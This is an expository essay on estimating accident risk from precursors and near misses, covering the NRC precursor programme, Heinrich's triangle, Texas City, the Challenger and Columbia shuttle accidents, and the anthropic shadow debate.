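Almost any fault could lead to an accident if enough other things went wrong, so analysts need a cut-off. The NRC's page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets it at a one in a million probability of an accident. An event at 1 in 10,000 or above is an "important" precursor, and one at 1 in 1,000 or above is a "significant" precursor. A single pump failing a test while an identical pump is ready is a component fault, and will often fall below the cut-off.

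A minor accident does some harm, but the harm may have no connection with the larger accident. If a technician at a nuclear plant breaks a wrist on the stairs, no further failure of pumps or valves would turn the fall into a meltdown. A near miss is an event that came close to causing serious harm. Some precursors are near misses, but most are much less dramatic. For example, mechanics may find that a generator could not have started at any time in the past three months. That can be a precursor even though nobody needed the generator during that time and no harm was ever close.

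### How a report becomes a probability

Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1978, recommended that engineers apply event trees to real incidents as well as imagined ones. The NRC started its precursor programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, thought the timing was unfortunate because everyone's urgent need to know whether another such accident was waiting to happen narrowed the programme's aims.

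The process begins with a report to the NRC. American law requires a reactor's owner to report any failure of a safety function and any departure from the basis of the plant's licence. Inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties can be severe, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute".

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory then screen the reports, now 100 to 200 a year. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), they drop about 85% of the reports for meeting none of the criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency generator. An analyst examines the rest. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event falls below the cut-off.

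For the events that remain, the analyst places what happened on an event tree for that plant. The imaginary reactor described earlier loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two generators and its steam-driven pump fails 1 time in 100. If the power fails while one generator is in pieces, the analyst gives both of those failures a probability of 1, because they happened, and leaves the other branches alone:

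1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This power failure is an important precursor, although everything needed that day worked. It would have scored one in a million if both generators had been available.

The calculation is different when mechanics discover that a generator has been out of action for three months but the power never failed. The plant has an average of 0.025 power failures in three months. Multiplying this by the 0.01 chance that the other generator fails and the 0.01 chance that the pump fails gives a 2.5 in a million chance of an accident. Almost all of this is in addition to the plant's normal risk, so the broken generator is a precursor too.

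The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired something or found another way to cool the core, and adjusts the figure. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

A worrying fault can get a low score because the calculation includes the length of exposure. In June 1980, a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down properly when its operators tried to stop it. Analysts put the conditional probability at about 3 in 10,000, mainly because the shutdown system had worked not long before. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (1983), Robert Minogue, the NRC's director of research, still considered the event a precursor of considerable importance.

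### Adding precursors together

Suppose precursors of type *k* occur at a rate of λₖ per reactor-year and each has a probability *p*ₖ of becoming the accident. The accident rate is then the sum of λₖ*p*ₖ over all the types. If type *k* occurred *n*ₖ times in *T* reactor-years, the natural estimate of λₖ is *n*ₖ/*T*. The estimated accident rate is therefore

(sum of the conditional probabilities of all the precursors observed) / *T*

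If a group of reactors has three precursors in 100 reactor-years, with conditional accident probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the probabilities sum to 0.0111. Dividing by 100 gives an estimated accident rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one accident in about 9,000 reactor-years.

By the rule of three, a hundred years without an accident would show only that the rate was below 3 in 100 per year. The precursors appear to give a figure about 270 times lower from the same period, but only the number of precursors came from the operating record. The rest of the estimate came from the conditional probabilities of an accident given each precursor, which nobody observed.

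The estimate also depends on the largest event, which accounts for 90% of the total. If such events occur on average once every 100 reactor-years, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in any given 100 reactor-years. Without that event, the estimate would have been 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth as high, for the same reactors.

### The first study

J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka carried out the first study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and published it in June 1982. They started with about 19,400 reports of events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. Of these, 52 had a conditional probability of at least 1 in 1,000. About 38% of the significant precursors involved human error.

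They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The estimates differ partly because a core can be badly damaged without melting down. In August 1982, Purple sent the results to the boards deciding whether to license new reactors (*Board Notification*, 1982), because they might change how the boards saw the risk. He added that the results were a contractor's assessment of the past and not the NRC's position.

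Three events accounted for most of the total. One was the accident at Three Mile Island itself, which entered the calculation with a probability of 1. Another was the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which burned the cables of many safety systems at once. The third was in 1978 at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to many of the control room's instruments. A steam generator boiled dry, and the reactor then cooled too quickly.

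Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate, so the study relied partly on the accident itself. American light-water reactors ran for 432 reactor-years in the period. Without Three Mile Island, the fire and the light-bulb incident contribute about 1.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, and the smaller precursors about 0.5. The Oak Ridge figures therefore suggest that an analyst with the same trees and failure rates in early 1979 would have estimated about 2 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, some forty times the figure in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

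The list of 52 also includes two events that followed much the same path as the accident. A relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and another stuck open at Three Mile Island on 29 March 1978, one day short of a year before the accident. Both appear near the bottom of the list, with conditional probabilities of roughly 1 in 1,000. The accident does not show that these figures were too low, because most precursors with probabilities of that size should not lead to an accident. The two events do show that reports of the relevant failure existed before anyone had a programme for analysing them.

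### The industry's criticisms

The most thorough criticism came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American industry had set up after Three Mile Island. Its reviewers concluded in September 1982 that the Oak Ridge estimate was 30 times too high. They thought that the event trees left out equipment that could have cooled the core and gave operators too little credit for improvising. Minogue compared the two sets of figures:

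| | Oak Ridge | Industry review |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry fire, conditional probability | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco, conditional probability | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Three Mile Island, weight in the total | 1 | 0.27 |
| Core damage per reactor-year, all events | 0.0045 | 0.00076 |
| The same, without these three events | 0.0005 | 0.00012 |

He found that, on a like-for-like comparison, the two totals differed by a factor of about 4 to 7 rather than 30. The industry gave Three Mile Island a low weight by spreading the accident over some 1,500 reactor-years of operation in several countries instead of the 432 in the study. This was unfair because the reviewers did not also look for precursors in the additional years. They also credited improvements that plants made after 1979, although Oak Ridge was estimating what the risk had been before then.

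The two teams disagreed much more about individual events than about the totals. Their probabilities of core damage differed by a factor of about 100 for the Browns Ferry fire and about 700 for Rancho Seco. Neither event led to core damage. The chance of both ending that way was 46% (0.61 × 0.75) on the Oak Ridge figures and nearly 100% on the industry's. By the odds rule, the good outcome favours the industry's figures by only about 2.2 to 1, which is too weak to settle which set was right. Without Three Mile Island, the estimate is about 2 in 1,000 on the Oak Ridge figures and about 1.3 in 10,000 on the industry's.

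Some of the criticisms exposed mistakes. Dairyland Power, which owned the small La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin, pointed out that Oak Ridge had misunderstood the reactor's cooling systems. Oak Ridge conceded that its estimate for one event there should fall from 0.018 to 0.00012, which removed the event from the significant list. Another NRC office objected that an average over all reactors hides the differences between them. If a few plants were much more dangerous than the rest, they would account for most of the large precursors, and the average would describe them better than it described a typical plant.

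The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety expected large differences between the two teams to remain even if both used the same detailed event trees, because so much depended on judgement. Its members thought the treatment of human error was especially subjective.

### Three statistical objections

An analyst can easily count the same risk twice. Suppose an accident requires both a power failure and a broken pump. In 100 years the power fails ten times. Engineers test the pump once a year, and on one occasion they find that it has been broken for the whole year. The pump is therefore unavailable 1% of the time, and the expected number of accidents in the century is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

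The analyst can get this figure, 0.1, by treating each power failure as a precursor with a 1% chance that the pump is broken, or by treating the broken pump as a precursor with 0.1 power failures expected while it was out of action. Adding both sets of precursors gives 0.2, twice the right answer, and the same mistake could triple the figure if the accident needed three failures. The Oak Ridge study acknowledged that its estimate might be up to three times too high for this reason. NRC staff thought the error could be larger and proposed separating the observed part of each event from the calculated part.

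The calculated part raises a more serious objection. People wanted to use precursors to check the probabilities that engineers had calculated with event trees, but the conditional probabilities also come from event trees. If a tree gives too low a chance that operators will misread their instruments, every precursor that passes through that branch will get too low a score. Minogue observed that figures further along the tree come increasingly from extrapolation rather than observation. He therefore considered the programme's best-known result, the frequency of core damage, its least reliable.

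Precursors can still test the early branches. Oak Ridge found that the rates at which equipment failed and accidents began were mostly within a factor of ten of those in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Precursors can also reveal missing paths. Minogue thought one could argue that Rancho Seco belonged to a class of accident that no earlier risk calculation had covered. He therefore ranked the programme's least-known use, finding the most dangerous events, first; finding gaps in the models second; and its best-known use, estimating the frequency of accidents, last.

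The remaining objection is that plants repair their defences after a serious event. The NRC expected that changes prompted by Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and two other incidents would remove about 85% of the risk in the study. Minogue assumed the repairs had worked and left out the three largest events. That reduced the estimate to about 5 in 10,000, close to the average of about 3 in 10,000 in the risk calculations plants had published by then.

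Dropping an event from the estimate once its cause has been fixed is reasonable for that particular fault, but if analysts do this for every event, the estimate will cover only the accident paths that have been found and not yet repaired. Three very large surprises had occurred in 432 reactor-years. New wiring at Rancho Seco prevents another accident with a light bulb, but it doesn't show how soon the industry will face a different kind of surprise.

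### What a Bayesian analysis can repair

A Bayesian analyst treats both the precursor rate λ and the conditional probability *p* as uncertain, and asks how probable the whole record is for each pair of values. If *n* similar precursors occur in *T* years and none becomes an accident, that probability is proportional to

λⁿ e^(−λ*T*) (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Each event enters the formula only once, which prevents double counting. The event tree now supplies only a prior for the conditional probability *p*, and the outcomes of the precursors can update that prior.

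A precursor that ends harmlessly can raise or lower the estimated accident rate, depending on what the analyst already knew about how often precursors occur. Suppose an analyst first estimates the precursor rate λ at 0.1 per year, based on about ten years of experience, and the probability *p* that a precursor becomes an accident at 0.1, based on about ten cases. The expected accident rate is 0.01 per year. Over the next ten years there are ten precursors and no accident. The estimate of λ rises to 0.55, the estimate of *p* falls to 0.05, and the estimated accident rate rises to about 0.028 per year. But if the analyst already knew that precursors occurred about once a year, the ten events would lower only the estimate of *p*, and the estimated accident rate would fall by half.

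The same scheme can account for repairs. An analyst who is 80% sure that a repair has closed off a path to the accident can keep 20% of the old event's weight instead of all or none of it. The percentage is still a judgement, but other people can see it and dispute it.

The formula reduces the dependence on event trees much less when *p* is small. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 precursors of some type become accidents would take about 3,000 of them without an accident. American reactors now have seven or eight precursors a year, so this would take about 400 years even if all of them were of that type. Precursors are common enough to estimate a conditional probability of 10% from experience, but for smaller probabilities the analyst has to rely on the event tree, whose estimate of the remaining steps to an accident can't be tested against experience either.

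### Results since 1980

Oak Ridge's next study covered 1980 and 1981. It found about as many precursors per year as before, but they were less dangerous, and the estimated frequency of core damage fell to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. The reports for 1984 to 1986 sorted the events by conditional probability but gave no overall frequency.

The number of precursors above one in a million fell from 33 in 1987 to 5 in 1997. Sattison warned against reading a trend from one report to the next, because the analysts had repeatedly changed the screening rules and the models. These changes meant that the same event could score differently in different years. The early studies used a few standard event trees for all reactors. By 1994 there were 75 separate models for individual plants, and analysts had begun to credit backup equipment that earlier models ignored.

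The largest events are better evidence of improvement, because a change in the rules is less likely to hide them. Since 1984 no American event has scored above about 1 in 100, whereas Browns Ferry scored 39 in 100 and Rancho Seco 25 in 100. The latest significant precursor on the NRC's list dates from February 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found the lid of the reactor vessel badly corroded. Analysts combined this with two other faults at the plant, a drain that debris might have clogged and pumps that might have failed, and put the probability at 6 in 1,000. About a hundred reactors have operated since the mid-1980s without a surprise on the scale of the 1970s. This is some evidence against the worry that large surprises would keep coming, though it does not prove that the models score events correctly.

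The NRC still runs the programme and published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. In the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) counted 165 reports for 2024, of which 24 needed analysis and 9 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where a generator had failed a 24-hour test and the owner had not reported the failure.

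The ten years to 2024 produced 74 precursors, the lowest total for any decade of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. Hunter found no significant trend in the overall rate and took this as a sign that oversight was working. But when two events carry most of the risk, one more or one fewer such event would change the combined risk considerably, and a test for trends will miss all but large changes. Less reassuringly, 16 precursors in three years involved failed emergency generators, equalling the highest number on record.

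### When a precursor can stand in for the accident

The American programme works as well as it does because reactors come close to meeting four conditions:

1. The precursor lies on the same causal path as the accident.
2. Analysts know which further steps would complete the path.
3. They can estimate the probabilities of those steps separately.
4. People report all the precursors, or a known share of them.

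Even reactors meet these conditions imperfectly. Sattison reports that analysts identified 28 precursors for 1990 but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. Analysts can test pumps to measure how often they fail, but it is harder to estimate the chance that a frightened crew will do the right thing. They must also estimate the chance of each step towards an accident given the plant's state that day. After a fire has burned through a bundle of cables, the usual failure rate of the pumps connected to them no longer applies.

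Reporting is the strongest point, though it has gaps. Owners do not normally have to report the failure of a part that has a spare, so an analyst can miss two such failures that overlapped. The generator at Waterford shows the value of inspectors as well as reports. If an industry reported only half its precursors, the estimated accident rate would be half what it should be. If the reported share rose from year to year, safety would seem to worsen even as the plants improved.

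### The accident triangle

Factories and building sites have long used a simpler version of the same idea. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would proportionally reduce the serious ones at the top.

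Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have pointed out that Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. A larger problem is that a single ratio combines accidents with different causes. Suppose a company's workers cut their hands 1,000 times a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each time, and fall from a height ten times a year, with a 1 in 10 chance. The cuts should cause 0.1 deaths a year and the falls 1. If better gloves halve the number of cuts, total accidents drop by almost 50%, but expected deaths drop by less than 5%.

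Heinrich described his ratio as applying to accidents of the same kind, which is much easier to defend. Ten falls that end in bruises are some evidence about the next fall. In the NRC's terms, he gave every event the same conditional probability of serious injury, and his figures are useful only when that is roughly true.

### Texas City

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 shows what can happen when people monitor the wrong path to an accident. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an old venting system and shot out of a stack open to the air. The vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

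The refinery had good figures for ordinary injuries. In 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Those rates mostly counted falls, cuts and strains. Measures that prevent many of these injuries, such as boots and handrails, do not stop liquid from escaping a tower.

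The explosion had real precursors. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated it, found that operators had let the liquid level or the pressure in the same tower rise too high during most of its start-ups in the previous five years. The same venting system had also released flammable vapour several times. These events were steps towards the explosion, and the remaining steps (more liquid, a spark, people nearby) were easy to identify. But managers had not investigated the abnormal start-ups as warnings. A count of these start-ups would have risen while the injury rate, which had little to do with the explosion, fell.

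### Accidents without precursors

Reactors produce precursors because they have several layers of defence, which can fail one at a time. When a single failure can turn normal operation into disaster, there are no partial failures to serve as precursors. Castle Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with lithium-based solid fuel, so no earlier explosion could have revealed on a smaller scale that its designers had misjudged one form of lithium.

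In other cases the early steps occur but leave no record. If propellant vapour did leak slowly past a valve on Mars Observer, a precursor was present for most of the eleven-month flight. Nobody knew about it, so it could not serve as a warning.

If every accident must begin with an observable precursor, a period without precursors can be much stronger evidence about the accident rate than a period without accidents. Suppose a critic says that a plant will have an accident once in 1,000 years on average, and that each precursor has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to one. The critic should then expect a precursor every ten years on average, and the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be only 0.7%. The chance of seeing no accidents in the same 50 years would be 95%, so their absence would be little evidence against the critic's estimate.

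A record without precursors can be about as strong as evidence of safety as people would like a record without accidents to be. However, a critic can easily object that the accident will come by a path with no visible early steps. No number of years without precursors can rule that out. The plant's defenders would need to argue from how the plant works that it could not fail all at once.

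## Near misses and what surviving them shows

Two airliners on crossing paths pass within 80 feet of each other, and both land safely. People can cite the same event as reassurance or as a warning. The U.S. Bureau of Transportation Statistics classifies such events by why the aircraft missed. One class covers cases where only chance prevented a collision, usually with less than 100 feet between the aircraft. Another covers cases where the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted.

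Without that information, a near miss could be evidence that the defences work or that they don't. People have the same argument about AI incidents they call warning shots.

### Skill or luck

Suppose that two aircraft end up on a collision course about once a year in some region, and that an observer gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses:

- **Strong defences:** a pilot or controller notices in time and turns an aircraft away 99% of the time.
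- **Weak defences:** somebody does so only 50% of the time.

If nobody notices, the aircraft miss each other anyway half the time. The odds rule then gives the following results for a single event:

| What happens | Probability, strong defences | Probability, weak defences | Observer's new confidence in strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody turns in time | 0.99 | 0.5 | 66% |
| Nobody notices, and they miss by luck | 0.005 | 0.25 | 2% |
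| They collide | 0.005 | 0.25 | 2% |
| They miss, and the observer doesn't know why | 0.995 | 0.75 | 57% |

If the defences against collision fail and two aircraft miss each other only by luck, the miss is exactly as strong evidence against the defences as a collision would have been. This is because, once the defences have failed, luck is no more likely to save a strong system than a weak one. A lucky miss is therefore an unusually good stand-in for the accident, since it provides the same evidence and nobody dies. But an observer who knows only that the aircraft missed becomes slightly more confident in the defences, even if luck was the reason.

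It can be hard to tell whether a defence or luck prevented an accident. A controller who spots the danger has used skill, but may have looked at the screen by chance. The calculation depends on how likely the same escape would be next time, so a second controller whose job is to watch the screen counts as a defence, while a colleague who happened to walk past counts as luck.

The example also assumes that dangerous encounters are equally frequent under both hypotheses. If they were ten times as frequent under the second, a near miss in a given year would favour that hypothesis by about 5 to 1, even if a pilot's skill had prevented the collision.

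### How people judge near misses

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat a lucky escape as a warning. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

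In a second set of studies, participants chose how much risk to take themselves. In one experiment, students operated a simulated Mars rover day by day, taking account of possible damage to its wheels, and their payoffs depended on the results. Both groups saw the same failure data, but only one also saw a paragraph about near misses, according to the experiment's electronic companion. Across these studies, people with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

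This choice need not be a mistake. Suppose nobody knows a rover's true failure rate in storms. If it has failed in four of ten storms and then comes through three more unharmed, the observed rate falls from 40% to 31%, and its driver has some reason to be bolder. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested that people felt safer without necessarily judging failure less likely. They speculated that the feeling came from association and the probability judgment from applying rules. If so, showing people the correct probability may not be enough to change what they do.

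How people respond to a near miss depends on which part of it they notice. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimated later danger when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions when they could see it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a family whose house comes through a hurricane untouched may feel safe, but may feel less safe if a tree has crushed the car next door.

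AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, says research unequivocally shows that people find near misses reassuring more often than alarming. Dillon's *Close encounters* is more cautious. It describes a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha threatened the state but struck North Carolina instead. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, but did not find one. A false alarm differs somewhat from a lucky escape, but the result is a reason not to assume that every harmless event makes people careless.

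In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found a related bias. They asked people to evaluate medical decisions that differed only in who had made them and how they had turned out. People rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a successful replication in 2023. This supports the study of the project manager more directly than it supports the studies of risk-taking.

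Organisations learn from some near misses, but a study of large American airlines, reported in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, warned that airlines may still take an averted collision as proof that their safety systems are satisfactory. 50SkyShades' *US airlines learning from accident close calls but they can try harder* describes an accident the researchers used as an example, in which the pilots of a Boeing 737 made a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway. The technique had worked before, and investigators thought it would probably have worked again if the runway had been longer. Some of the earlier landings that looked like successes may have depended on having runway to spare.

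Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) reports a study of NASA, which had lost two space shuttles after years of warnings. In the study, people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

### Challenger's seals

The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found that it had eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. That flight landed safely, as did later flights with similar damage. On 28 January 1986, a joint leaked on Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

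Before the Challenger accident, NASA had seen erosion reach about a third of the way through an O-ring and concluded that the ring had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. A bridge has a safety factor of three if it can carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

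The engineers expected the rings to hold because they thought that a small amount of erosion would stop once the ring had moved into place, and that the second ring would provide a backup. But cold rubber is stiffer and moves into place more slowly. Surviving erosion in warm weather was therefore weak evidence that the rings would hold in freezing weather, even if the engineers' explanation was correct for the earlier flights.

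The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, urged NASA to postpone it because of the cold. Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made* recounts that a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The evidence seemed mixed because the comparison covered only flights with damaged rings, and some of those had launched in warm weather.

The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose where to divide warm from cold after seeing the data, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence. Still, the comparison shows that people need the uneventful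 flights to interpret the near misses.

### Columbia's foam

Insulating foam had come off the shuttle's external fuel tank since the early flights, although the original requirements did not allow debris to strike the shuttle. The Columbia accident investigators found signs of foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA came to treat the damage mainly as a repair job between flights.

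On 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam broke away from a ramp near the front of the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and made a hole in its left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven crew members died. Even after the accident, the programme's manager publicly doubted that foam was the cause because it was so light. Investigators later fired a similar piece at a wing panel, and it made a large hole.

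Foam was known to have come off the same ramp on six earlier missions. If each such loss had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been a 5% chance that all six missions would end safely. Six safe missions could therefore rule out only very high probabilities of disaster. The many missions that lost smaller pieces from other places added little evidence, because a small piece does less damage and may not hit the wing at all.

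### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept the damaged seals, a process she called *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers saw a departure from the design, analysed it, and found a reason to accept it. When the next flight landed safely, they took this as support for their analysis. Somewhat worse damage then seemed like a small step beyond what they had already accepted.

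Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which required them to document each risk and justify accepting it. She did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She later worked with the Columbia investigators, who found a similar history with the foam.

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch, but a senior executive told their manager to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Perrow has a strong case about that final night, but Vaughan's account better explains the previous four years, when many of the same engineers had judged the erosion acceptable.

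Normalization of deviance is also easier to recognise after an accident than before one. Engineers often see something unexpected, investigate it and correctly conclude that it is harmless. If they had to stop whenever a machine departed from its design, they could hardly operate anything new. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its two accidents, most of them with some loss of foam, so accepting a departure from the design did not make an accident imminent.

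To use Vaughan's idea as a warning, people need to be able to tell a sound explanation from a convenient one. Before the next flight, they could ask engineers to say how much erosion would count against their theory. If the engineers respond to worse erosion by raising the limit instead of reconsidering the theory, the safe landings were not testing it.

### Learning from one event

When accidents are very rare, waiting for more data may not be an option. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations interpret rare events. According to a summary published by an American patient-safety agency, it discusses two approaches: experiencing a rare event more richly, or simulating the experience.

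An investigator can get many observations from one event. After a near collision, they can find out when each pilot saw the other aircraft, whether the alarm sounded, and what the controller was doing. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends that airlines take this approach and treat a single event as a detailed story instead of one data point. It notes that aviation has fewer accidents to learn from because of its success.

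The second approach is to ask what else could have happened, such as whether two aircraft would have collided if one had arrived two seconds earlier. Engineers do this when they analyse accident precursors. An organisation can therefore learn about accidents without having had one, but part of its evidence comes from its own model of what could have happened.

Studying one near miss in detail cannot entirely replace observing many. The alarm, the pilots and the controller in one near collision may all have been affected by the same storm, so they cannot be counted as three independent tests. A good investigation can show how a disaster could happen, but not how often it will. Investigators may also choose the details that support what they already believed.

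March and colleagues recognised that organisations want interpretations that their members agree on and that are correct, but the methods they described guarantee neither agreement nor correctness. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* adds that people are unlikely to learn from a rare event if they think they have nothing to learn. NASA's managers agreed for years that foam was a maintenance problem, and each safe landing made it harder for anyone to reopen the question.

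### The anthropic shadow

Investigators could study the Columbia disaster because other people survived. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the historical record misleading about such risks.

Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose that it has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

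- 500 have no eruption, and people survive on all of them.
- 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them.

There are now 550 planets with survivors, and only 50 of them, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of the eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, the general formula for the share of survivors with an eruption in their past is

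PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, however common eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history when judging the risk of events that would certainly wipe them out. They call the catastrophes missing from survivors' records the *anthropic shadow*.

The anthropic shadow, the bias in the record of past catastrophes that comes from our having survived them, should be strongest for large, recent events. An asteroid impact that wiped out most species 65 million years ago left time for humans to evolve, but a similar impact a million years ago might have prevented it. Ćirković and colleagues point to a chart of known craters in which few of the most recent are large. They acknowledge that erosion and poor dating also affect such records.

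People can avoid much of the problem by using evidence that does not depend on their own survival. Astronomers can search for asteroids directly and estimate how often stars explode by looking at other galaxies. The problem matters most for risks that people estimate mainly from the Earth's past, such as enormous volcanic eruptions.

### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors will tend to have fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest, but denies that they should therefore raise their estimate of the rate. Raising it would mean taking their survival as given and counting only the rest of the record as evidence. But survival is itself evidence of a low rate, because people are more likely to survive for a long time if eruptions are rare.

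The two effects cancel out. Suppose people have survived 11 periods and find one eruption in their past. They compare a high eruption rate of 1 in 2 per period with a low rate of 1 in 11. The chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%.

At the high eruption rate, the chance of surviving each period was 55%, and the chance of surviving all 11 was about 0.14%. At the low rate, the chance of surviving all 11 was about 39%, so survival favours the low rate by about 281 to 1. The anthropic shadow is the comparison among survivors only, where a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as common at the high rate as at the low rate.

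| Evidence | What it favours |
|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | Low rate, 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was one eruption | High rate, 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | Low rate, 72 to 1 |

If a coin landed heads once in 11 tosses, the result would also favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by 72 to 1, so the danger of extinction has made no difference. Once people know how many eruptions there were, they can learn about the chance of surviving an eruption from the fact that none was fatal, but they learn nothing more about how often eruptions occur.

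A defender of the shadow may answer that people could not have observed their own extinction. Thomas responds by imagining Jill, an observer on Mars who studies the Earth's history and would have been alive whatever happened there. She can clearly use the Earth's survival as evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas argues that this gives neither of them evidence about volcanoes.

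Suppose a man must pick one of two six-chamber revolvers at random, spin the cylinder and fire at himself. One revolver holds one bullet and the other holds five. He survives, and must now spin and fire again with either revolver. His survival is evidence that he picked the safer one, even though he could not have observed the other outcome. The probability that he is holding the safer revolver is now 5 in 6, so he should keep it. He has a 72% chance of surviving the second shot if he does, and a 28% chance if he switches.

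Thomas's argument depends on a disputed view about how people should reason from their own existence. He thinks they should ordinarily match their confidence to known chances, without first asking how each outcome would affect the number of people. On some other theories, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from a group of observers. If there are many inhabited planets, and the group contains only observers at the same stage of their planet's history, the shadow can return. But that choice of group is hard to justify, and other choices give different answers.

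The dispute has only a modest effect on some estimates. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who also objected to the collider's safety argument, used the Earth's late formation to estimate how often a natural event might destroy everything in our part of the universe. They concluded with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years by treating the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as an accident-free record.

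Thomas holds that a long record can be strong evidence even about extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is roughly a million times more likely if the annual risk of natural extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. But this record covers only dangers present throughout the period, so it provides almost no evidence about a technology invented last year.

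### Decades without nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have a much shorter record. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in the 77 years since, no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. If the annual risk had been constant, the rule of three would put it below about 3.9% with 95% confidence. That is not very reassuring, since at 3.9% a year a war would be more likely than not within 18 years.

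The record also does little to distinguish between the estimates people argue about. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is 93% if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 and 46% if it is 1 in 100, so those years favour the lower estimate by only 2 to 1. They are stronger evidence against an annual risk of 3%, which would have given a 10% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

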